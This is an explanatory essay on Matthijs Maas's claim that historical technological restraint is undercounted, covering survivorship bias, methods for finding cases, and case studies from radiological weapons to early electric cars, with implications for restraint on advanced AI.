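# Why technological restraint is hard to see: Matthijs Maas on technologies that were never built

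## What does Maas argue, and why would restraint leave few traces?

Technological restraint is a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI governance, argues that people have held back promising technologies more often than is commonly supposed, and that later generations overlook many of these episodes because a technology that nobody built leaves little to notice. He disputes the common view that restraint cannot last for powerful technologies because whoever abstains falls behind competitors, and somebody eventually builds them. He made the case in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a short essay for a debate hosted by the legal forum Verfassungsblog on longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. He chiefly had advanced artificial intelligence in mind.

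### The case for inevitability

According to Maas, competition is the usual reason people doubt that anyone could hold back advanced AI. On this view, a government or company that declines to build a powerful technology gives rivals an advantage in war or trade, and those rivals may be less careful with the technology, so one party's restraint achieves little. Restraint by everyone would work, but the parties would have to negotiate a ban, watch one another for cheating and enforce the terms, which is very hard for a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses.

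Allan Dafoe, then head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the mechanism in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Historians have an old saying that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an edge from it, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants it, though the process can be slow, and a long peace may postpone it for generations.

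Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the automation start-up Mechanize, argue more bluntly in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI agents able to fully replace human workers are inevitable, because they will be so much more useful than tools that only assist. They think the only real choice is whether to speed up the process or wait for someone else to do it. This is technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology.

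The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its strongest general form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general knowledge and instruments may improve until the neglected route takes very little effort.

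Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. Permanent, worldwide restraint would be an example of the second.

So Maas and Bostrom conflict less than one might expect. Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so a country could hold back a weapon for a century without refuting it. The conjecture could also be true if everybody had a capability and left it unused, since Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. A list of projects that governments dropped in the twentieth century can't count decisively against a claim about the indefinite future. It can only challenge the everyday version of the claim, that competition will deliver any promising technology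 fairly soon, whatever anyone decides.

Another argument for the long-run version does not depend on rivalry. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg considers many well-meaning parties who could each release something harmful and must each judge the harm alone. Some will judge wrongly, and one mistake is enough to cause the harm. As an invented example, if each party has an independent 5% chance of going ahead in error, the chance that at least one does so is 40% with ten parties and 92% with fifty. Sandberg and his collaborators call this the unilateralist's curse. Better institutions and shared information can weaken it, but restraint under these conditions requires every party to hold back, which gets harder as the number of capable parties grows.

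Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite position. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay for the magazine *Wired*, he considered the dangers of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies and concluded that no shield against them would work. He drew on the history of nuclear and biological arms control and called for "relinquishment", meaning a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

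Maas thinks Joy's account of the risks is partly out of date, but he shares Joy's question of whether people could give up a powerful technology if safety required it. People's answers depend heavily on what they think has happened before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that prominent debates about the future of AI are better understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change than as disputes over material facts. If they are right, a systematic error in how people read that history could seriously distort these debates, and Maas claims to have found one.

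### What Maas claims and what he disclaims

Maas's definition of restraint requires a decision. "Indefinitely" means without a fixed end date, which is weaker than for ever. Delay is broader and covers any technology that arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone decided to hold it back. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator is an example. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s and engineers finished most of it only in 1991, although Sandberg notes that the machining of Babbage's day was probably precise enough. The gap alone is not evidence that anybody chose to withhold the machine.

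This distinction is easy to miss because Maas groups both sorts of episode together as candidate cases of restraint, meaning historical episodes that look like restraint but still need checking. His Verfassungsblog essay lists delays of decades or centuries, including that of the flying shuttle. It reached weavers only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity earlier. By his own definition, such a delay is not restraint. The essay also lists technologies that people envisaged and then gave up, from radiological weapons to an early Soviet computer network. Maas has put his working list at about 160 candidates and says that many of them need much further analysis.

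Maas argues that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest, and better than many people expected at the time. He also argues that observers today undercount episodes of restraint or mistake their causes. Undercounting can distort forecasts that take the outside view, meaning they rely on how often similar things happened before rather than on the details of the case at hand. Forecasters who start with too low a frequency of past restraint will be too pessimistic about future restraint, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

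Maas presents restraint as a backup that researchers should understand in case the world needs it, and he allows that it may turn out not to be desirable. He does not say that governments should stop AI, or that they could do so easily. He writes that being less pessimistic about restraint is no reason to become highly optimistic, and that several conditions that helped restraint in the past are weak or missing in AI. He finds no "blueprint for a reliable policy path" in the history.

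Maas kept to these limits when public interest turned to a pause. For Chalmers' April seminar, *Pausing AI?* (2023), he restated the thesis and added that it does not mean that restraint on AI is currently desirable, or that it would be an easy, wise or competitive strategy. In June he discussed the case studies with the philosopher John Danaher in a podcast episode, *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023). Danaher calls the slowdowns "apparently successful" in his notes, a sensible qualification because the cases are still under study. The summary of Maas's later book, Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, similarly describes AI's trajectory as "not preordained" and its governance as a human choice.

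### Four ways to miss a case

Maas speaks of "epistemic hurdles". The error they lead to is more commonly called survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen. Maas does not use that term in the essay, but it fits his argument well, with the technologies that people built as the survivors.

An instance of restraint disappears most completely when nobody records it. Officials consider a device, decide against it and leave no clear account. Maas notes that his survey covers only publicly documented cases, so it may undercount cases of restraint.

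Secrecy makes such gaps more likely. A patent normally makes an invention public in return for a temporary monopoly. But the US government has kept some patents secret since at least the 1930s, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 formalized the practice by allowing secrecy orders where a patent would harm national security. According to Sandberg, the system appears to have kept technologies out of the public domain, and it reduced follow-on invention and commercial use even where officials later lifted the orders. Secrecy can therefore both hold a technology back and hide the evidence. However, a secrecy order does not prove restraint, because the state may be developing the invention in secret, as it has done with nuclear technology.

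Often a record does exist, but hardly anyone reads it. Maas observes that new weapons and failures of arms control are well remembered, while proposals that came to nothing end up as "obscure footnotes". Specialists can find those footnotes, but someone forming a general impression of how technology develops will remember the hydrogen bomb and will probably never have heard of the weapons that were never built.

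Restraint can also go unnoticed because people don't know the technology was ever an option. Few would guess that the United States had a Cold War project to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit. Because nothing like it is in wide use today, people have no reason to ask who decided against it. The relevant file could go unread even in an open archive, since people search for things they already suspect.

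Finally, a reader may know of the decision and misread it. According to Maas, the usual misreading is that the technology was probably never viable, that those in charge realised this, and that they would have raced to build it had they seen a chance. This is the most consequential error because it protects the inevitability view from any evidence. People who hold that view can count every technology that was built as confirmation and dismiss the rest as unworkable.

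But Maas concedes that people did end some projects because they thought them unworkable or too costly, rightly or wrongly, or thought that other technologies made them redundant. He attributes other cases to political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". So even if restraint was common, restraint out of caution may have been rare. A project that ended because of a quarrel between ministries is weak evidence that people can give up something dangerous because it is dangerous.

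Dafoe describes a bias in the opposite direction. Scholars who study technology at close range, he told 80,000 Hours, tend to find individuals, ideas and decisions, while those who study long stretches of history tend to find patterns that look determined. A close study will rarely include a war, and much of the effect of competition comes from people who anticipate a threat and adapt before it arrives. A historian who reads the minutes of a cancelled project will therefore see a choice, but may miss that it was available only because no rival was pressing at the time. Better archives would help with the hurdles Maas describes but would do little to correct this bias.

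### The bias as a formula

The argument becomes clearer with some simple algebra, which is not in Maas's essay. Let r be the true share of proposed technologies that people restrained. Let p be the chance that a restrained technology enters the record, in the sense that a later reader finds it and recognises it for what it was, and let q be the same chance for a technology that people built. Then:

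observed share of restraint = rp / (rp + (1 − r)q)

The top of the fraction is the restrained technologies a reader can see, and the bottom is all the technologies a reader can see. If p and q are equal, the observed share is r on average, even if many records are missing. The observed share falls below r when p is smaller than q, and the four hurdles are reasons to think it is. The hurdles also compound, so if 56% of restrained technologies got past each one in turn, only about 10% would get past all four.

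In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed technologies, people built 700 and chose not to build 300. If each built technology has a 90% chance of entering the record and each restrained one has a 10% chance, a reader will find, on average, 630 built technologies and 30 restrained ones. The reader would then estimate the share of restraint at 4.5%, when the true share is 30%.

The result depends only on the ratio of p to q, and nobody has measured either. If built technologies were twice as likely as restrained ones to enter the record, the observed 4.5% would imply a true share of about 9%. The true share would be about 16% if they were four times as likely, and about 49% if they were twenty times as likely. The record alone cannot show which ratio is correct, so the argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

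Even the direction holds only on average, because the cases differ widely. States document a treaty banning a weapon about as well as any decision they make, while a project that a ministry quietly stops funding may leave only a line in a budget. The cases of restraint that people remember are therefore likely to be skewed towards treaties. This supports one of Maas's practical points, that an outside view should also count cases where domestic science, politics or law held a technology back.

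The count should also include only feasible technologies, meaning those people could have built with the knowledge and resources of the time, whatever they then believed. People who drop an impossible project give up little, and their decision is not evidence of whether people can forgo a real advantage. Suppose that 200 of the 300 restrained technologies in the example were never feasible. Among feasible proposals, the true share of restraint is then 100 of 800, or 12.5%.

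If a researcher recovers 150 of the 300 and checks none of them for feasibility, the estimate is 150 out of 780 (the 150 plus the same 630 built technologies), or 19%, which is too high. If the researcher checks all 150 and finds that a third were feasible, as in the whole group, the estimate is 50 out of 680, or about 7%. That is too low, because half of the feasible projects are still missing. Finding more abandoned projects raises the estimate and removing the infeasible ones lowers it, so a survivorship argument alone does not justify treating a long list of abandoned projects as a corrected frequency.

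The figure of 1,000 proposals also depends on what counts as a proposal. Sandberg remarks that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. If every conceivable device counted as a proposal, nearly all technology would count as restrained and the figure would be useless. Maas avoids this by concentrating on technologies that looked strategically promising, many of which people at the time thought inevitable. This restriction is reasonable, but he does not say how serious a proposal must have been to qualify, and r could change a lot depending on the threshold.

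### The comparison with the anthropic shadow

Maas suggests that people should correct for these hurdles just as they should correct for the "anthropic shadow" when they estimate the risk of extinction. Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* describes the anthropic shadow as a selection effect that prevents observers from seeing certain kinds of catastrophe in their recent geological and evolutionary past. Because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and people who do not correct for this will underestimate the danger.

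Restraint resembles the anthropic shadow in that the process that produced the evidence also removed some of it, and the missing part would change the estimate. But the anthropic shadow arises because an extinction leaves no observers, whereas historians would be at work today whether or not anyone had built a nuclear-powered aircraft, and only the records of the decision are at risk. In the formula, p is exactly zero for an extinction in one's own past, so an observed share of zero is compatible with almost any true frequency. For restraint, p may be small, but the cases Maas lists show that it is above zero.

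A true anthropic shadow would apply to one narrow class of technologies, those capable of wiping out humanity, and it would count against Maas. If somebody had used such a device and killed everyone, no historian would be left to record that restraint had failed. Survivors can only look back on a history in which every such device either stayed unbuilt or did not wipe out humanity, which makes restraint look more reliable than it was. Sandberg considers it lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive, specialised plants. He thinks that if household ingredients had been enough, wide knowledge of the method could very plausibly have ended civilisation. Some of the apparent success of restraint over the most dangerous technologies may be luck of this sort.

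Missing evidence is at least partly recoverable for any event short of human extinction. Governments declassify files, and a historian who knows what to look for can start from a footnote and document a whole case. Researchers can therefore raise p, which they could not do if they were studying the extinction of their own species.

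## How can researchers find cases of restraint?

Researchers can start by collecting examples, as Maas did. He describes his project as a survey of technologies that people delayed, held back, or developed and then abandoned, together with the likely reasons. He put the working longlist online as a public database. He distinguishes between restraint chosen by one party alone, coordinated among several parties, and imposed by outsiders. He also rates, subjectively by his own account, how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

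It matters who did the restraining, because a case is most useful to people in a similar position. The US defence research agency DARPA acted alone when it dropped its ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s, whereas treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. If one country uses sanctions or air strikes to stop another's weapons programme, the case fits poorly with Maas's own definition of restraint, because the second country has not decided to withhold anything.

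Maas advises researchers to count domestic causes as well as treaties, and several examples in his Verfassungsblog essay would never turn up in a search of treaties. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest among French officials helped to end the hovertrain project. Early funding and hardware favoured AI programs that manipulate symbols, which may have delayed neural networks by decades. Maas calls this a "hardware lottery", a term he borrows from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. A researcher would have to read budgets, company papers and committee minutes to find such cases. This wider search also brings in more episodes that are not restraint, since the sawmill investors misread the law and nobody chose to hold neural networks back.

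Maas has published a collection and classification of cases, but no formal search procedure. He does not say in his essay which archives or books he searched, what he looked for, or when he stopped. *Can we pause AI Development?* calls the database an "incomplete longlist" in its notes. Without a procedure, other researchers cannot repeat the search or work out which kinds of case it tends to miss.

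### Premodern and lost technologies

Maas returned to the problem of historical evidence in two essays on his Substack newsletter, both online by June 2026. They discuss technologies that societies developed differently or lost. Neither essay adds cases of restraint, because neither is about decisions to refrain, but both are relevant to what evidence researchers should accept when looking for such cases.

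In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects to people who dismiss premodern evidence by saying that the society in question was not a real technological civilisation. He considers several ways of drawing that line, including monuments, lasting art, the welfare of the population, resilience against rivals, and contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. The last looks the most promising, but historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so it does not settle whose technology counts. Maas accepts that recent societies may teach more about the present, but he wants researchers to include older cases and weigh them afterwards.

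Part of his argument is about which evidence survives. He cites Benjamin Breen's "wooden stupa effect": people who rank civilisations by their ruins will underrate those that built in wood. The effect is named after towers that the Kushan built in what is now Peshawar in the second century CE. The towers stood 400 to 700 feet tall, higher than almost anything in Rome at the time, but they were wooden, and lightning fires eventually destroyed them completely.

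Premodern cases are harder to use as evidence of restraint than for Maas's purpose in the essay. Archaeologists can often establish that a society lacked some tool, but to show that it chose to do without the tool, they need a record of somebody considering it. Such records are rarest for the distant past, and for most societies that lacked a given tool, nobody can say whether anyone ever turned it down. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate is an exception because it had a policy on firearms, which Maas counts as a 250-year ban.

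*Technically Lost* is about technologies that people once had. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2011 that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide, and Maas tests this claim against dozens of candidates, which he grades from −1 to 8. The lowest grade is for "memory mirages", technologies that never existed, such as Archimedes' solar heat ray. Higher grades cover technologies that engineers could revive with varying effort, and some that societies lost and later rediscovered. Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon, ranks higher still because its exact composition remains unknown, although later weapons have equalled it. Grade 8 is for "dark matter" losses, technologies that once existed but that nobody remembers. Maas finds surprisingly few technologies that are both lost and unequalled.

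A longlist of cases of restraint can also include projects that sound real in later accounts but that no government seriously proposed. It will miss decisions that left no trace.

If engineers today struggle to build an abandoned device, that does not prove the original team would have failed. Maas notes that know-how can fade in little more than a decade after production stops. In the late 1980s, the makers of American nuclear warheads forgot how to produce Fogbank, a highly classified material, and engineers had to work it out again in the early 2000s.

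### Starting from a forgone benefit

The research group AI Impacts looks for a narrower set of cases than Maas does. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms to others. Researchers gather possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading. They then choose a promising one and work through a guide of standard questions, recording how much value the actor gave up and why. In October 2023, AI Impacts still listed the guide as forthcoming.

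A case must therefore pass two tests. The incentive must have been large, and the concern that overcame it must have been about something other than the decision-maker's own immediate interests. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separately lists cases that seem to pass only the first test. By October 2023, the group had investigated three cases that it thought passed both: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It listed eleven more entries, from airships to human genetic engineering, as plausible but uninvestigated.

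Researchers can disagree about whether a project passes the second test. Maas includes Excalibur, a proposed American missile defence system, among the projects the United States gave up out of concern over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which had not investigated Excalibur, provisionally put it on the separate list.

Jeffrey Heninger applies the method to geoengineering in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). He examines a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. He estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same cost or less, and an oil company would gain little. The worldwide benefit is thus 100 to 1,000 times the gain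 to the actor with the strongest incentive to go ahead.

Heninger traces the resistance to research. Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publications on geoengineering to one or two a year. Crutzen, a journal editor, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But between 2010 and Heninger's report in 2023, two attempts to run outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles failed. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Heninger thinks large countries are unwilling to act without experiments that measure the risks.

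This example is less clear-cut than the two tests suggest. Shifts in rainfall or unknown side effects could hurt the country doing the spraying, so its caution may be partly selfish. Heninger also describes obstructed research, not a government that considered the technology and declined it, so it is hard to identify the decision that Maas's definition requires. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes a start-up that did go ahead. In April 2022, Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico's Baja California, hoping that they would burst and start to cool the planet. A few balloons are far from a global programme, but they show that restraint by large states doesn't necessarily stop others.

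Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa reviewed the three investigated cases in April 2023, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* His biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. Getting Covid vaccines out two months sooner could have prevented many deaths, for example, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. An estimate of the benefit to society can therefore greatly overstate what anyone gave up. The same caution applies to Maas's phrase "strategically promising", which doesn't specify who stood to benefit or by how much.

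### Asking when an invention became possible

Researchers can also look for technologies that arrived suspiciously late. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, explains how to judge this in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published by The Roots of Progress. Researchers first find out when the invention became technically possible, which depends on the underlying science, components, materials and manufacturing methods. They then find out when it had a market, meaning that someone could produce it commercially at a price customers would pay. They measure any delay from the point when both conditions were met.

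Even then, some delay is normal. Crawford is not surprised by a delay of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for an earlier one. The delay depends on how much research is under way, how quickly researchers communicate, how large the market is, and whether a taboo discourages inventors. Only an unusually long delay needs a special explanation, and a taboo is only one possible explanation.

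Showing that an invention was overdue takes a lot of evidence. In another essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford says that a researcher must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because one missing item could have ruled out a practical version. He learned this from his work on the bicycle. He had described its first forerunner as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, until Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly used brass ball bearings, which were much newer. Crawford was also surprised that navies did not adopt flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s. Then he read an essay by Anton Howes and realised that sailors needed telescopes to make out distant flags, so the systems had become practical much later than he had thought.

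Maas's candidates need the same scrutiny. He says that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel replied, in an online comment on a collection of such cases, that the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If poor batteries were the obstacle, drivers a century ago gave up much less by choosing petrol than the cultural explanation implies.

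One of Crawford's readers objected that his model is hard to falsify because social context can explain any delay. Crawford says he can't immediately think of a gap that the model fails to explain, which somewhat supports the objection. The model is more useful for ruling out false cases of restraint than for confirming real ones.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Brian Potter has since used the AI model Claude to check systematically whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. He found that most could not. A systematic list is better evidence than a handful of striking delays because it includes inventions that arrived on time. But an AI model learns the history of technology largely from written accounts, and it could overlook a small component just as Crawford did.

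Potter's result gives some support to technological determinism, since it suggests that inventors seldom leave a practical idea unused for long. But it can't show how often people refuse a technology for good, because a list of inventions leaves out any weapon that every government has declined to build. Timing tests measure delay only among technologies that were eventually invented, so they have the same survivorship bias that Maas wants to correct.

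### Choosing cases in which nothing happened

Political scientists face a similar difficulty when they study revolutions and wars. To test an explanation, they need "negative cases" in which the event did not occur, and history contains millions of them. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to use only negative cases in which the event was possible. They note that most scholars would see little point in testing a theory of social revolution on the United States in 1900.

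The rule has two uses in the study of restraint. Researchers asking why governments build some weapons and not others should leave out those that no government could have built. To learn why governments hold back, researchers need to compare cases of restraint with projects that went ahead although stopping was a real option, which Maas's longlist does not supply. For example, if bureaucratic infighting turned up in half of all abandoned projects and in half of all completed ones, its presence in the abandoned projects would not be evidence that infighting causes restraint.

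But possibility is often a matter of degree. *Negative Case Selection*, a methodological appendix to a later study, notes that the principle works better with theories built on clear-cut categories than with theories about probabilities. If engineers gave a design a one-in-five chance of working, the researcher must still decide whether to include it.

Researchers also need to judge whether a technology was feasible without relying on whether it was later built. If they count only technologies that were eventually built as feasible, they will exclude every case of lasting restraint. Prototypes, test results and engineers' assessments from the time are better evidence.

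### Examples or a frequency

Maas and AI Impacts both start from episodes that already look like restraint. This is a reasonable way to show that restraint can happen, since one sound case is enough, but it cannot show how often. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidates but does not give the total number of serious proposals. If all of the candidates proved genuine, they would make up 40% of 400 proposals but only 1% of 16,000.

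To estimate how often restraint occurs, researchers need a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. They might trace what happened to every new weapon in a defence ministry's research plan for 1960. Engineers will have completed some and found others impossible, and officials will have replaced some with better designs and deliberately withheld others. A project that ended quietly is as likely to be in the plan as one that later became famous.

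A random sample of 200 feasible proposals would be enough to tell whether restraint happens in about one case in eight or one in a hundred. If the true share were 12.5%, the sample would give an estimate between about 8% and 17% roughly 95% of the time. Such a study would still miss ideas that never reached the ministry and plans that remain secret. It would also describe only the kind of technology and the period that the plan covered.

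Among Maas's examples, nuclear weapons programmes come closest to this design. He counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Because the count includes the programmes that produced a bomb, researchers can use it to estimate the proportion that states abandoned. But researchers who decide today which states considered a bomb seriously enough to count already know which ones built one.

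## Do the best-known cases hold up?

One sound case is enough to show that people can hold back a useful technology. In an ideal case, someone powerful wanted a feasible technology, somebody decided against it for reasons other than its uselessness, and it then stayed unbuilt or unused worldwide. Five examples from Maas's Verfassungsblog essay vary widely in how close they come to this ideal.

### Radiological weapons

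A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to kill people or make an area too dangerous to enter. Maas says the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned such "death dust" weapons, and the historical research supports him. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces programmes in those three countries and in Iraq, and a more doubtful one in Egypt. At least three states tested the weapons, but there is no evidence that any state deployed them.

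Engineers could make prototypes, but building an arsenal was much harder. The material had to emit strong gamma rays and have a half-life (the time it takes half of it to decay) of several weeks to about a year. An army could not store material that decayed faster, and enemy troops could cross ground contaminated with slower-decaying material before the dose became fatal. The Americans chose tantalum-182 but had no dedicated plant to produce it because plutonium for atomic bombs took priority, according to Kaplan's interview *Death Dust*.

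The idea still had powerful supporters. King (2022), in *A weapon too far*, notes that the Nobel physicist Arthur Compton proposed American radiological weapons in May 1941, and that US defence officials later thought they might be more valuable than chemical weapons. By the end of 1953 the US Chemical Corps had designed a cluster bomb that could contaminate an area twice the size of Gibraltar.

Britain's decision is the easiest to follow. William Marley, a physicist at the Atomic Energy Research Establishment, reported in 1949 that pilots would need about four inches of lead shielding and that heavy rain or a hose could disperse the material. He also warned that many survivors would die of bone cancer years later, which would probably be "a serious political embarrassment". In October 1953 officials recognised that the reactors at Windscale would never produce enough material to contaminate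 more than a very small area. The next month, the Chiefs of Staff ruled that Britain should put no effort into developing the weapons. They thought chemical weapons were more effective and that developing radiological ones would take resources from the atomic bomb.

The American programme also lost the competition for funding to chemical and nuclear weapons, and its advocates never won broad support in the armed services or Congress. The Soviet programme began in 1947 and lasted about a decade. According to Potter and colleagues, it faded because of similar competition, bureaucratic barriers and the departure of its main advocates, and less because of health and safety.

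So governments seriously considered the weapon and decided against it, and so far their restraint has held worldwide. But they gave it up mostly because they had better ways to kill people or deny territory, which makes the case much weaker evidence that states will forgo a decisive advantage because it is dangerous.

No treaty stopped them either. Washington and Moscow later drafted a ban on radiological weapons but failed to get it agreed, and the UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) still urged states to start negotiating a binding ban on their use. Potter and colleagues also point to renewed Russian interest, this time in a giant nuclear-powered torpedo with an especially toxic radioactive payload.

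The case does fit Maas's claim that restraint leaves few traces. When Potter and colleagues interviewed international inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons, some very senior ones did not know or could barely remember the details of the country's radiological programme. The British files were closed to researchers without explanation from 2018 to 2020.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

Maas says that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a programme. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Maas is right on the broad count, since 21 of the 31 countries (68%) never acquired the bomb. But of the 17 that launched a programme, only seven (41%) ended up without the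 bomb.

The gap comes from the 14 countries that explored the idea and went no further. A country has to launch a programme before it can build a bomb, so these 14 were bound to count as cases without a bomb. Some of them may have made a real sacrifice, while others may have commissioned a study and found little reason to continue. Adding seven more countries that only considered a bomb would bring the total from 31 to 38 and raise the share without one to 74%, even if none of the seven had come close to building one.

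Other counts show the same pattern. In a book cited in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang finds that at least 29 countries made some effort towards nuclear weapons and 19 specifically tried to develop bombs. A second summary of Bleek's study gives 16 launched programmes instead of 17.

| Count | Explored or made some effort | Launched a programme or tried to build a bomb | Acquired weapons | Share without weapons, broad count | Share without weapons, narrow count |
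|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek, main summary | 31 | 17 | 10 | 68% | 41% |
| Bleek, second summary | 31 | 16 | 10 | 68% | 38% |
| Narang, via MIT | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% | 47% |

"Most" is therefore accurate only if the count includes countries that never got beyond exploration. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) writes that more than thirty states "initiated" nuclear weapons programmes and just ten acquired the bomb, but the larger figure includes countries that only explored the option.

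Two countries also need to be reclassified if the share is to count states that gave up the bomb, rather than states that never had one. South Africa built about half a dozen weapons and then dismantled them, so it should count as having given up the bomb even though it is one of the ten states that acquired it. Iran launched a programme without acquiring a weapon, but Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* describes it as the one country that has pursued a bomb recently, so it should not yet count as having stopped. These two corrections cancel out, and the narrow share stays at 41%.

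With so few countries, how a single country is classified also affects the share. Hymans, a political scientist, disputes an earlier dataset that lists Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990. His detailed study found that Argentina never had a weapons project. Removing one such country from Bleek's 17 would lower the share from 41% to 38%.

Many governments clearly did decide, but not always freely. Ten states tried to develop the bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded, according to a review of Narang's book (NDU Press, 2024). Secret programmes risk violent reprisals and crippling sanctions. If air strikes or sanctions ended a programme, that shows outsiders can impose a limit, but it is not restraint by Maas's definition.

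Alliances are another reason states stopped, according to research that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites. A country that can rely on a nuclear-armed ally gives up less by abstaining, but its restraint depends on the ally keeping its nuclear weapons.

Treaties probably helped as well. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with the pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. They also list its failures, including secret programmes in Iraq and Iran and North Korea's defection.

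None of this kept the bomb from being built, and Our World in Data notes that the number of countries with nuclear weapons, now nine, has never been higher. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The much lower total is strong evidence for Maas's claim that restraint has gone better than people expected at the time. It shows that many states can do without a weapon that others already have, but it is weak evidence about whether the first country able to build one would hold back.

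### Military weather modification

Maas writes that treaties led to the end of the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, but the dates make this unlikely for the best-known one. American aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes with heavier rain. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in 1977, five years after the flights had ended and after press reports had exposed them. The treaty may still have discouraged anyone from starting again.

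ENMOD is also narrower than a ban on the technology. It forbids only hostile uses that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Countries that joined can still develop weather modification and seed clouds for peaceful purposes.

The bigger problem is feasibility. Sandberg counts ENMOD among the more successful attempts to restrict a technology, but adds that cloud seeding in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. A state that gave up the right to use it therefore lost very little. Fifty years of generous military funding might have produced something better, but the same could be said of almost any failed technology. To make the case convincing, a historian would need to find military research that was making progress when somebody stopped it.

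Sandberg's account contains a better example of a treaty that came before the weapon. In 1995, states agreed to a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that production and proliferation had appeared imminent, and that this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon of military interest had been banned before it was used in battle. The protocol has wide support, and interest in such weapons appears low, but armies have developed lasers that dazzle people and may partly get around it. Still, the states that accepted it seem to have given up a weapon they could soon have had.

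### Early electric cars

The electric car differs from the weapons cases because no government or company had to decide against it. Maas attributes its decline partly to ideas of masculinity, while Gietelink Oldenziel thinks poor batteries are a far more plausible explanation.

Another reader defended the cultural explanation by arguing that it can't be neatly separated from the technical one, because what counts as a good car depends partly on what people want to do with it. The reader suggested that people thought of electric cars as feminine partly for technical reasons, since the cars made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand. Electric cars also polluted far less, and if buyers had cared more about that, manufacturers might have invested more in them, and the cars might have become cheaper and better.

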